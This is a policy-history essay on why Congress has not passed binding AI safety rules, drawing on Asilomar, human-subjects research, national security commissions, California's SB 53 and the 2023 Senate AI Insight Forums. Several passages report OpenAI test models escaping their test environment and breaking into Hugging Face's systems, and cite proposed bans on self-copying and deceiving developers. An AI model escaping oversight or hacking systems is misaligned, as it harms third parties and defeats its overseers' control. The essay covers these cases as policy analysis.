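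A bipartisan bill is not enough to produce binding rules, since both unsuccessful efforts had one. An existing agency does not seem necessary, since Congress created the SEC and the car safety agency when it needed them. The lack of a dedicated AI regulator would therefore not by itself prevent a strong law.

Subpoenas and staff helped Pecora a great deal, but good evidence does not always lead to legislation. Haugen supplied the kind of internal documents that Pecora had to demand, but KOSA still has not passed. Ribicoff's inquiry benefited as much from General Motors' behaviour as from its own investigation.

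Every effort faced organised opposition. In the three successes, a scandal or disaster left the industry less able to resist. Divisions among supporters also hurt the more recent bills. Supporters of privacy legislation disagreed about state laws, and supporters of children's safety legislation disagree about the duty of care. The two chambers also passed different car safety bills in 1966, but they settled their differences within weeks. An AI safety bill could fail for similar reasons even if most members wanted one, particularly if it overrode state laws.

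A visible disaster looks like the strongest explanation, mainly because Congress acted so quickly after thalidomide, though it is easy to see a disaster as decisive in hindsight. If the 2022 privacy bill had passed, historians might now describe Cambridge Analytica as the scandal that made it possible. After the crash of 1929, Congress did not pass a securities law until 1933, after an election had changed who held power.

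Five cases cannot show how much any of these features raises the chance of a law. The three successes are famous because they succeeded, and the list omits forgotten hearings and rules that began with expert bodies. A single case can only disprove a sweeping claim, such as that hearings never lead to strong laws or that a lopsided committee vote ensures passage.

Congress also worked differently at the time of the older cases. In 1966, ending a filibuster took two-thirds of the senators voting, a higher bar than today's 60 votes, yet the car safety bill passed with no votes against it. Senators used the filibuster much less often then, and committee chairs had more control over which bills reached the floor. A senator who held hearings like Ribicoff's today could need far more help from party leaders to pass a bill.

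## Historical cases of expert bodies that met before binding rules

Pecora and Ribicoff used hearings to expose what an industry had done wrong. The senators who held the 2023 AI forums instead wanted their guests' advice on a technology whose dangers were still uncertain. Governments have sought similar advice from experts on genetic engineering, cyberattacks and research on people, and California has sought it on AI. Some of that advice became binding, but never because the experts had agreed on it.

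### Genetic engineering, 1974–1979

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a source such as a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until an international conference could discuss them. Researchers generally did so, although no law required it.

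About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They had to guess at the risks, because nobody could measure them without doing some of the experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Laboratories would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments, including some with the DNA of very dangerous microbes, would have to wait.

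A committee advising the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, met immediately after the conference. It recommended that NIH use the Asilomar conclusions as temporary guidelines while it wrote fuller ones. NIH issued the fuller guidelines in June 1976, which included many of the Asilomar principles, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The 16 months between the conference and the guidelines were much shorter than the four-year average in GAO's sample.

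NIH could move quickly because it was setting conditions on its own money. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. But NIH had no power over laboratories that took no federal funds, so a drug company could legally ignore the guidelines.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, closed this gap locally. On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council held a heated televised meeting about banning the research altogether. The city then asked a board of residents to study the question, and in February 1977 it made the guidelines, with some additions, a local law that also covered private companies.

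Closing the gap nationally was harder. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to find ways to apply the guidelines to everyone. Government lawyers who discussed the problem agreed that an executive order could not cover privately funded laboratories without a statute authorizing it. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. One House subcommittee held 12 days of hearings between March and September 1977, according to the title page of the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

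Supporters disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones like those in Cambridge, a kind of dispute that also helped to stop the 2022 privacy bill. They also disagreed about whether a new commission or the health department should be in charge. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against the stricter proposals. Meanwhile, specialists at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the weakened *E. coli* used in most laboratories was very unlikely to start an epidemic, even with foreign DNA in it. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September.

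NIH relaxed the guidelines at the start of 1979, exempting several classes of experiment, and again as laboratories gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. It amended them as recently as 2024. None of these changes required a new statute. An agency regulating AI might need the same freedom to tighten its rules, because models have been gaining abilities.

### Research on people, 1972–1991

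In July 1972 the Associated Press reported that the U.S. Public Health Service had spent 40 years observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Survivors testified at hearings that Kennedy's health subcommittee held in 1973.

Kennedy wanted a permanent board with power to regulate experiments on people. He settled for a temporary advisory commission, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued its own regulations in May 1974. The signalling theory of oversight predicts this kind of bargain, since the department acted while a tougher bill was pending. President Nixon signed the *National Research Act* (1974) six weeks later. The first part of the Act funded training awards for researchers, which were unrelated to Tuskegee but gave members another reason to vote for the bill.

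The National Research Act of 1974 required institutions that wanted federal research grants to have a review board check each study's risks and consent procedures. It also created an 11-member national commission and specified that no more than five members could be researchers who had experimented on people.

The commission could only make recommendations, but Congress required the secretary of the department to respond to them. The secretary had 60 days to publish each recommendation in the Federal Register and invite comments. Within 180 days of publication, the secretary had to decide whether to adopt it and publish the reasons for any refusal. *Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (1979), one such notice from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, invited public comment on a commission report. Congress used the same procedure for a later presidential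 ethics commission. *Sec. 300v-1* of the U.S. Code applies the 60-day and 180-day limits to any federal agency that receives one of that commission's recommendations.

A clause like this stops officials from quietly shelving a report, though it does not make anyone agree with the experts. A published refusal also gives critics something specific to attack.

The national commission is best known for the Belmont Report, named after the Maryland conference centre where members met for four days in 1976. The report set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and connected them to practical duties, such as obtaining informed consent and not choosing subjects merely because they are poor or easy to reach. The department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, rewrote its regulations along these lines in 1981. That year, the presidential commission recommended that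 all federal agencies adopt the regulations. A decade later, in June 1991, 15 departments and agencies issued a shared version, known as the Common Rule.

The federal government also enforces the Common Rule mainly through research funding. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, federal officials suspended almost all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University for several days. The rule does not cover privately funded research, though other laws may, as FDA regulations do for drug trials.

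In 2016 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, urged agencies to wait to revise the Common Rule until a new national commission could study the subject, according to Ambrose (2016). The agencies overhauled the rule anyway in January 2017, more than five years after they began the revision. They had no deadline for replying formally to the committee's advice.

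### Two national security commissions

In 2018 Congress set up two commissions through the annual defence authorisation act. Congress has passed this act every year for more than six decades, so members like to attach other proposals to it. Tama found that commissions created in a crisis have more influence, but neither of these two followed a single disaster.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission studied how to defend the United States from cyberattacks. Four of its 14 members sat in Congress, including its co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. In March 2020 it published 82 recommendations, then drafted statutory text for more than 50 proposals. Congress put roughly 25 of the recommendations into the next defence act, including one that created a national cyber director in the White House.

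The National Security Commission on AI had 15 members, including executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. It had no sitting legislators, but MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce* reports that Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik pushed for its creation and then led the House subcommittee that handled its subject. Langevin was also a member of the Solarium commission.

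The AI commission made lawmakers' work easier by adding an appendix of legislative language to its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). Some of its ideas went into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. The following year, Langevin and Stefanik offered 11 amendments based on its recommendations. The House committee adopted them by voice vote, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, but this was only the committee stage. The think tank CNAS (2021) reported that "several" of the commission's recommendations reached the final act.

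These successes were less demanding than an AI safety statute would be. Most of the provisions gave instructions to the government, so companies had little reason to fight them. The 2021 act required a committee of agencies to write a strategic plan for AI within two years, including plans for safety research, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. A section of the 2022 act required the Pentagon to report on what it was doing about the commission's recommendations. AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies that section as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector.

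Adopted proposals can also be lost later. According to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, published at FDD by the Solarium commission's successor project, the government had fully implemented about 35% of the 82 recommendations, down from 48% a year earlier (about 29 recommendations, down from 39). The exact figures deserve some caution because the project wants the proposals adopted and has to judge what counts as "implemented." But the decline fits Lewis's finding that agencies are less permanent than they look.

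### California's working group and SB 53

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on the largest AI models. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A new state board could have changed which models the law covered. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the state debate, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

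Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost and that no "empirical trajectory analysis" supported it. He then asked three academic leaders to organise such an analysis: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

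Their working group published a draft in March 2025, listed two dozen outside reviewers, and took further comments. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out that June. It set out eight principles and took no position on any bill. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to include many of the group's ideas (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

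The Assembly committee's analysis makes it possible to compare the group's advice with the final text.

| The working group's advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Companies should disclose risks and safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on each new model they release |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps even when no law has been broken | Protects employees who work on safety and report serious dangers, but not contractors |
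| Encourage independent evaluation | Companies must describe any outside evaluation, but need not have one |
| Require developers to report harmful incidents, and let users report them too | Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days; the public may also report them |
| Make thresholds easy to revise, including what they measure | A state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them |
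| Avoid thresholds based on a company's general characteristics | The strictest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |

The group's broad approach survived, but legislators weakened several of the stronger provisions in the last weeks of bargaining. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes these changes to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, supported the bill.

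The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft of the bill would have let the state attorney general update the definitions by regulation. Dropping that power made the law less durable, because only another statute can now change its main threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations.

The law took effect in January 2026. In late July, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains why. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its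 own developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories shortly before the final vote.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Newsom signed two more AI laws in September. One lets the state certify independent organisations to review AI models, and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that neither law requires developers to be audited.

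Newsom also ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory verification, wider incident reporting and shutdown powers. This revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the State of California blamed "inaction by Congress" for leaving the state to act. On November 18, the governor's office announced its next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

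New York and Illinois have passed similar laws based on published safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. Baumgartner and Jones described this pattern of states copying one another before Congress acts.

### Do expert bodies favour insiders?

Critics of expert bodies argue that experts invited to write the rules will protect their own field. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the people who met at Asilomar in 1975 as "an elite group". They discussed laboratory safety and largely set aside wider questions, such as biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that scientists were making public policy in private.

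The AI commission invites the same suspicion, since some of its members worked for companies that sell AI to the government. In 2020, after a privacy group sued, a federal judge ruled that the commission must open its meetings. The ruling rested on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, *P.L. 92–463* (1972), which covers groups that advise the president or federal agencies but not forums that advise only members of Congress.

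California's experts also belong to a small circle. Scott Singer was one of the two lead writers of the working group's report and the lead writer of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. By the time the Carnegie report came out, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, one of the report's advisers had moved to OpenAI, and another contributor had joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. The people who design the rules, enforce them and have to obey them may therefore know one another well, though none of this shows that the experts' advice was biased.

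*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter et al., 2016) argues from the history of the first NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves effectively. The Asilomar conference is good evidence that they can agree to precautions that slow their own work. It was a fairly easy test of self-regulation, though, because the dangers turned out to be smaller than expected and NIH never had to stop a profitable line of research.

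Congress can limit insiders' influence through the way it designs an expert body. Researchers were a minority on the national commission on human subjects, and the public could comment on its recommendations. In California, the expert working group endorsed independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits from SB 53, so the experts were not the main source of the bill's weakness. Companies could still have lobbied the legislature if their experts had been excluded from the working group.

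### What made the advice binding

| Case | What the experts supplied | What made it binding | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Precautions matched to estimated risk | Conditions on NIH grants | Federally funded laboratories |
| Human subjects | Ethical principles and detailed recommendations | A statute, agency rules and conditions on grants | Researchers with federal funding |
| Security commissions | Recommendations and draft statutory text | Annual defence acts | Mostly federal agencies |
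| California | Principles for disclosure and reporting | A state statute | Developers of frontier models |

Experts were useful in all four cases because they gave officials something specific to adopt. At Asilomar they turned a vague fear into a list of precautions, and the security commissions saved congressional staff months of drafting. But even when the Asilomar scientists agreed, neither they nor NIH could require drug companies to follow the precautions.

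Grant conditions would have little effect on frontier AI, because the leading developers do not depend on federal research money. The government could attach safety conditions to its purchases of AI, but a company could avoid them by giving up the contracts. A defence act could impose a duty on private developers, although the two commissions' record offers little evidence about whether it would survive industry opposition. Only California's statute put duties directly on the companies that build the models.

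Congress could also create an expert body on AI and require an agency to respond to its recommendations within 180 days. That would work only if the agency already had the power to adopt them. Like King and Gallagher, the four senators who organised the 2023 forums were members of Congress, but they then published a policy roadmap rather than draft legislation.

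## The 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted the forums with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four senators could not mark up a bill as a group. But Schumer largely controlled which bills reached the Senate floor, so the forums had a more powerful sponsor than most committee hearings do.

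### Why Schumer did not rely on hearings

Schumer announced the forums at a Washington think tank in June 2023, in a speech launching his SAFE Innovation Framework, a list of goals for AI law (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). He called innovation the "north star" and used the letters of SAFE for four conditions on it. Security meant keeping dangerous AI from hostile states and rogue groups, and protecting workers' jobs. Accountability covered harms such as tracking children, exploiting addicts and copying artists' work. Foundations meant democratic institutions, above all elections. Explainability meant users should be able to find out why a system gave a particular answer.

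The framework did not specify who should test AI models or what the penalties would be for companies that broke a rule. Its clearest legal duty concerned explainability. Schumer wanted to require companies to show users, in simple terms, where an answer came from, but he admitted in the same speech that even experts could not always explain these systems' answers.

Schumer said he was adding a new process because AI was changing quickly and Congress had almost no earlier AI legislation to build on. At an ordinary hearing, each senator asks questions for five minutes, often on a different subject from the last senator's. Schumer thought Congress could not work out good policy this way before the technology changed again. He wanted experts who disagreed to debate one another in the same room and do "years of work in a matter of months". The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate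 AI Working Group, later added that no single committee has jurisdiction over all of AI.

The forums were meant to supplement committees. Schumer said that committees would remain the main source of AI legislation, and he had already asked their chairs to look for bills that both parties could support.

### Who took part

The hosts invited all senators and relevant staff but kept out the press and the public. The table combines the participant list in the working group's later report with attendance notes from an independent record, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). "Industry" includes investors, consultants and trade associations.

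| Date in 2023 | Topic | Participants | From industry | Senators reported, besides the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Opening forum | 31 | 19 | More than 60, probably including the hosts |
| October 24 | Innovation | 21 | 8 | At least 3 |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 | 4 | No list |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | 9 | No list |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 | 5 | 11 across both forums that day |
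| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | (as above) |
| November 29 | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| December 6 | Long-term risks | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| December 6 | National security | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | | 174 | 76 | |

Published counts of the experts range from the working group's "more than 150" to more than 170 in Fortune (2024), with other press reports giving about 165. The total is 165 using Miller's count of 22 participants at the opening forum, and 174 using the working group's list of 31. Nine organisations have two people each on the longer list, so the nine extra people were probably colleagues who came along. Five people appear at two forums each, so the 174 entries represent 169 individuals.

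About 44% of the 174 places went to industry, 32% to think tanks, advocacy groups and other nonprofits, 11% to universities and 9% to labour unions. The remaining 4% went mostly to state election officials and people who had left government or the military. Some classifications are debatable, such as counting Eric Schmidt as a nonprofit leader because he chaired a policy group, although he used to run Google. Industry had 61% of the places at the opening forum and 40% at the other eight, close to its share of witnesses at AI hearings in 2025.

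Nobody on the list worked for a federal agency, although federal officials have long been common witnesses at hearings. Senators therefore learned a lot from the forums about what companies and advocates wanted, but little about whether an agency had the staff or legal power to enforce it.

Senators' interest fell sharply after the first forum, which had famous guests, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and a crowd of reporters for senators to talk to afterwards. Attendance at the later forums was poor, as Mayhew's theory would predict. Miller names 15 senators, besides the hosts, who attended at least part of a forum from November 8 onwards. Only one of the 15, Bill Cassidy, was a Republican. Miller's lists may be incomplete, and staff also came, but the lists suggest that the forums did little to build Republican support for a bill that would need 60 votes.

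### What participants said about safety

Schumer says in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that he asked participants at the opening forum whether the government had to play a role in regulating AI, and that every one of them raised a hand. Miller reports that the participants then disagreed about what that role should be. Some wanted a new AI agency, and others preferred to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards.

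Several people at later forums asked for specific duties. Damon Hewitt, a civil rights lawyer, wanted developers to test AI tools before and after releasing them, much as builders must assess a project's effect on the environment. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wanted a law against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions when there was an equally accurate model that people could understand. According to Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, most participants at the liability session thought that whoever was best placed to prevent a harm should be responsible for it.

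The eighth forum, on long-term risks, dealt most directly with frontier models. Three of its participants asked for strong federal powers over them.

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio compared powerful AI systems to new drugs. Under his proposal, a developer would have to show that a potentially catastrophic system was safe before fully training or deploying it. A regulator would hold an off-switch, keep a register of advanced models, and decide whether a company could release a powerful one for anyone to download.

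*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) also put the burden of proof on developers, but at the point of release. Because "safe" was too vague a standard, Russell proposed starting with a few forbidden behaviours, including copying itself without permission and breaking into other computer systems. A model that did any of these would come off the market immediately, and its provider might be fined. A rule that applied only at release could have missed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. Bengio's proposed check, which would come before release, would have had a better chance of catching them.

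The third proposal came from Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to control very capable AI. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) asked for a federal office that could license frontier development. Until that office existed, companies would have to test for dangerous abilities and report the results to the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute, which could halt development in an emergency. Bourgon also wanted Congress to clarify when developers were liable for damage. The statement noted that President Biden's recent executive order clearly required companies to report test results but did not clearly require them to run the tests, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing.

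Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, opposed almost all of this. Ng, who ran an AI investment fund, compared AI models to electric motors. A powerful motor can run a car or a weapons factory, but governments regulate the car and the weapons, not horsepower. Licensing would also help large companies keep out new competitors. As an illustration, Ng estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century by multiplying three probabilities:

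- a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: 1 in 1,000
- other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it: 1 in 100
- it gains the means to do so: 1 in 100

The three probabilities multiply to one in ten million. Ng called the assumptions debatable, and the product depends heavily on them. If each probability were ten times higher, the product would be one in ten thousand.

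Ng and Bengio were partly arguing about different harms. As Ng said, a small model can give bad medical advice as easily as a large one. A rule based on computing power would not address that. Bengio worried about abilities that had so far appeared only in models trained with enormous amounts of computing power. He proposed using computing power as a temporary stand-in for those abilities because regulators cannot know what a model will be able to do before a company builds it. A law could regulate both medical uses and frontier models. Ng also supported some regulation, including rules for risky applications and a duty on the largest platforms to give information to agencies, researchers and journalists.

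In their statements, the two leading developers neither asked for legislation nor opposed it, and they gave senators no text for a bill. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) describes Anthropic's policy of pausing the training of stronger models if its safety measures fall behind, and offers the policy as a possible prototype for regulation. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) describes OpenAI's plans to measure catastrophic risks and its voluntary promises to the White House.

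Others disputed the subject of the meeting. Haven, who ran the nonprofit research institute Data & Society, called for enforceable rules against the harms AI was already causing and argued that these rules were also the best preparation for later dangers (*Written Statement*, 2023). Hodan Omaar, of a technology policy think tank, thought talk of "God-like" AI was misleading (*Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023).

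Schumer opened the session by giving each participant 30 seconds to state the probability that advanced AI would be disastrous. Some declined, and the other answers varied enormously, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Russell told Miller that the people who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. This suggests biased advice, although a person might also invest in AI because they sincerely believe it is safe. Ng thought nonprofits had the opposite incentive, since they can raise money by exaggerating the danger.

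### The May 2024 roadmap

The working group published its conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a "roadmap" of about 20 pages plus appendices. Its most precise request was that Congress reach at least $32 billion a year in non-defence AI spending as soon as possible. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended building up to that level, with $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. Jalonick (2024) reported the figure as $32 billion over three years, but the roadmap's wording is "per year", and the commission's schedule adds up to $56 billion over its first three years. The working group also asked for defence funding but gave no total.

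Its requests on safety were much weaker:

| What participants asked for | What the roadmap said |
|---|---|
| Government approval before a company trains or releases a dangerous model | Committees should work out when to require an evaluation before release |
| Mandatory tests for dangerous abilities | Companies should test their models, and committees should support better testing methods |
| Clearer liability for developers | Committees should consider whether the law needs new standards |
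| Power for a regulator to stop a dangerous project | Nothing |
| A national privacy law | Support for a "strong comprehensive" law |
| More money for AI research | At least $32 billion a year, with a detailed list of programmes |

The chapter on AI risks gives committees six tasks. One, work on pre-release evaluations, could eventually lead to a duty on developers, but none of the six names an agency to enforce a duty or a penalty for breaking it.

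Some of the language sounds stricter than it is. The roadmap only encourages companies "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards", and the industry could write those standards itself. One item asks committees to review whether "other potential uses for AI should be either extremely limited or banned", without naming any. The roadmap also only asks committees to consider its clearest ban, on using AI to give citizens social scores.

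The roadmap identified six bills by number and endorsed all or part of each. As it describes them, they would fund research and prize competitions, give researchers computing resources, help small firms borrow money for software, collect data on automation, and study gaps in financial regulation. None would require a developer to test a frontier model.

The working group made one good recommendation for a durable rule, which was to base regulation on what AI systems can do and update the rules regularly as research improves. But it did not say whether Congress or an agency should make the updates.

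The safety chapter is probably weak partly because the hosts sought consensus among participants with very different interests. According to the roadmap, everyone at the innovation forum agreed on more research money, which could help the companies, universities and some of the nonprofits there. Participants at the eighth forum disagreed about licensing, so a document limited to points of agreement would leave it out. By contrast, Pecora and Ribicoff recommended new laws without first asking bankers and carmakers to agree to them.

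### The dispute over closed doors

Schumer said that privacy made the discussion more honest, and some participants agreed. Todd Young was surprised by how little serious disagreement there was. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected the opening forum to be "a nothingburger" but found it extremely helpful. The format also let participants reply to one another, which witnesses answering five-minute rounds of questions at hearings can seldom do. But time was short. At the fourth forum, 16 participants shared two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each, and the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, used a notable amount of that time.

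Senator Elizabeth Warren attended the opening forum and called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who took part in the second forum, approved of seeking bipartisan agreement but told Tech Policy Press that the effort did not otherwise serve the public.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who lead an AI policy group, wrote to Schumer in June 2023 asking for public meetings. They repeated their criticism after the 2026 elections in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), arguing that the forums gave executives extraordinary access and left no comprehensive public record. They say that without open hearings, the press and public did not understand the proposals or the need to act, which contributed to the failure to pass a law. They point out that even the commission on the September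 11 attacks held public hearings.

The complaint about access is strongest for the opening forum and the one on national security. Fortune (2023) wrote that only powerful technology executives were invited to the first session, but the working group's list also includes three union presidents and several civil rights leaders. Miller called the national security forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine, with only two civil society groups and one union among many technology and defence companies. The complaint is weaker for the other forums. One participant, Mike Capps, told Fortune that by the end the guests included many people "who do real work".

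The forums left more written statements than critics suggest, but a poorer record of the discussions. The roadmap links to statements from all but three of the participants at the second to ninth forums, about 140 in total, which is more than many hearings produce. However, it links to none from the opening forum, and the Senate published no transcripts. The official summary of the eighth forum is one paragraph long and names nobody. Schumer's question about the probability of disaster became public only because people in the room told reporters. Without a transcript, nobody outside the room can check whether the answers followed financial interests, as Russell claimed.

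### Why the forums did not lead to a safety law

In December 2024, Schumer told the Senate that both parties had reached significant compromises, and that he and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had agreed that committees should try to finish AI legislation that year. He said Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after the November elections (Congressional Record, 2024). He praised Rounds and Young and blamed a handful of others.

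Outside reporting supports part of this account. Axios (2024) reported that a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, had kept several bipartisan AI bills out of larger packages that Congress had to pass. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. But his opposition began before the elections. In late July he had proposed replacing one of the bills with a ten-year moratorium on AI rules like Biden's, and the proposal had no co-sponsors, according to Axios (2024). The elections mainly gave Cruz more power, because he was about to become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. There was also resistance in the House, where Kevin McCarthy, the Speaker before Johnson, opposed a new AI agency in September 2023 (Grisales, 2023).

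The forums also used up time. Schumer had promised a faster process than hearings, but the roadmap came out 11 months after his speech, leaving fewer than eight months in that Congress, including an election campaign. Schumer then decided to pass individual bills as they gained support instead of one large package, according to Axios (2024). The Commerce Committee also had to reschedule a markup several times. The forums were not the only cause of the delay, since committees could have drafted bills during the forums, as some senators did.

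It is harder to show that secrecy mattered. There was no similar set of open forums for comparison, and the public could already follow AI policy in other ways, including the AI hearings that three Senate panels held in the same week as the opening forum. Years of open hearings had not produced a general privacy law or a children's online safety law either. Cruz said he objected to the content of the bills, and Hickok and Rotenberg give no evidence that a better informed public would have changed his mind.

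A stronger version of their argument is about public votes. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, told Schumer that large technology companies usually lose when senators have to vote in public, and cited the Senate's overwhelming vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. It complained that good bills had too often died before reaching a public vote, including while Schumer was majority leader. On this view, senators could have exposed the opposition by forcing public votes in 2024, even if the forums had stayed closed. The bills might still have failed, since opponents can filibuster, but voters would have known who stopped each one.

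The May 2024 roadmap, which Schumer helped to write, contained no binding safety rules, and it came out six months before the elections. Secrecy and the departure of the Republicans who left the talks therefore cannot fully explain the lack of such rules. The later negotiations may have produced stricter proposals, but they were also private, so outsiders cannot tell what was being proposed when the Republicans left.

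## What Congress enacted on AI after the forums and hearings

The May 2024 roadmap left legislating to committees. By December 2026 Congress had passed a law against intimate deepfakes and added AI provisions to the annual defence acts, but it had not required any developer to test a frontier model.

### From licensing to "disastrous"

On May 15, 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican, hosted a dinner for colleagues with Sam Altman. The next day Altman told Richard Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence*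 (2023). Blumenthal said Congress had failed on social media and now had to act on AI before the threats became real. Martin Heinrich, who would soon co-host the forums, warned that moving fast also carried risks, according to The Spokesman-Review's article of the same title.

Within days of the hearing, Senator Michael Bennet reintroduced a bill for a commission with power to write rules for large digital platforms, including their use of algorithms (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Senator Bennet proposes federal commission to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2023). He had first introduced the bill a year earlier, so the hearing gave him a good time to reintroduce it but was not the source of the idea. In June, Lieu and others proposed a 20-member expert commission, half chosen by each party, that would write three reports over two years (Rep. Lieu's office, 2023). Congress passed neither bill.

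In July 2023, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from AI academics and the founder of an AI company, who each suggested ways to regulate the technology, according to IAPP's *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions*. That September, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework that included licensing by an independent body. Two years later they introduced a safety bill that would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. The bill is the best evidence that the 2023 hearings had influence, because its sponsors were the two senators who ran them. But it had not reached a floor vote by the time Congress left for the 2026 elections.

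Altman's position had changed by then. On May 8, 2025, he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by Ted Cruz, and said requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He still accepted some regulation, preferably one light federal framework instead of many state ones.

The reversal shows how little a company commits itself to by testifying, though a witness may change his mind for good reasons and a licence can take many forms. Altman's offer in 2023 placed no burden on OpenAI unless Congress took it up, and two years later the company faced a president and a committee chair who both wanted less regulation.

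### What became of the recommendations

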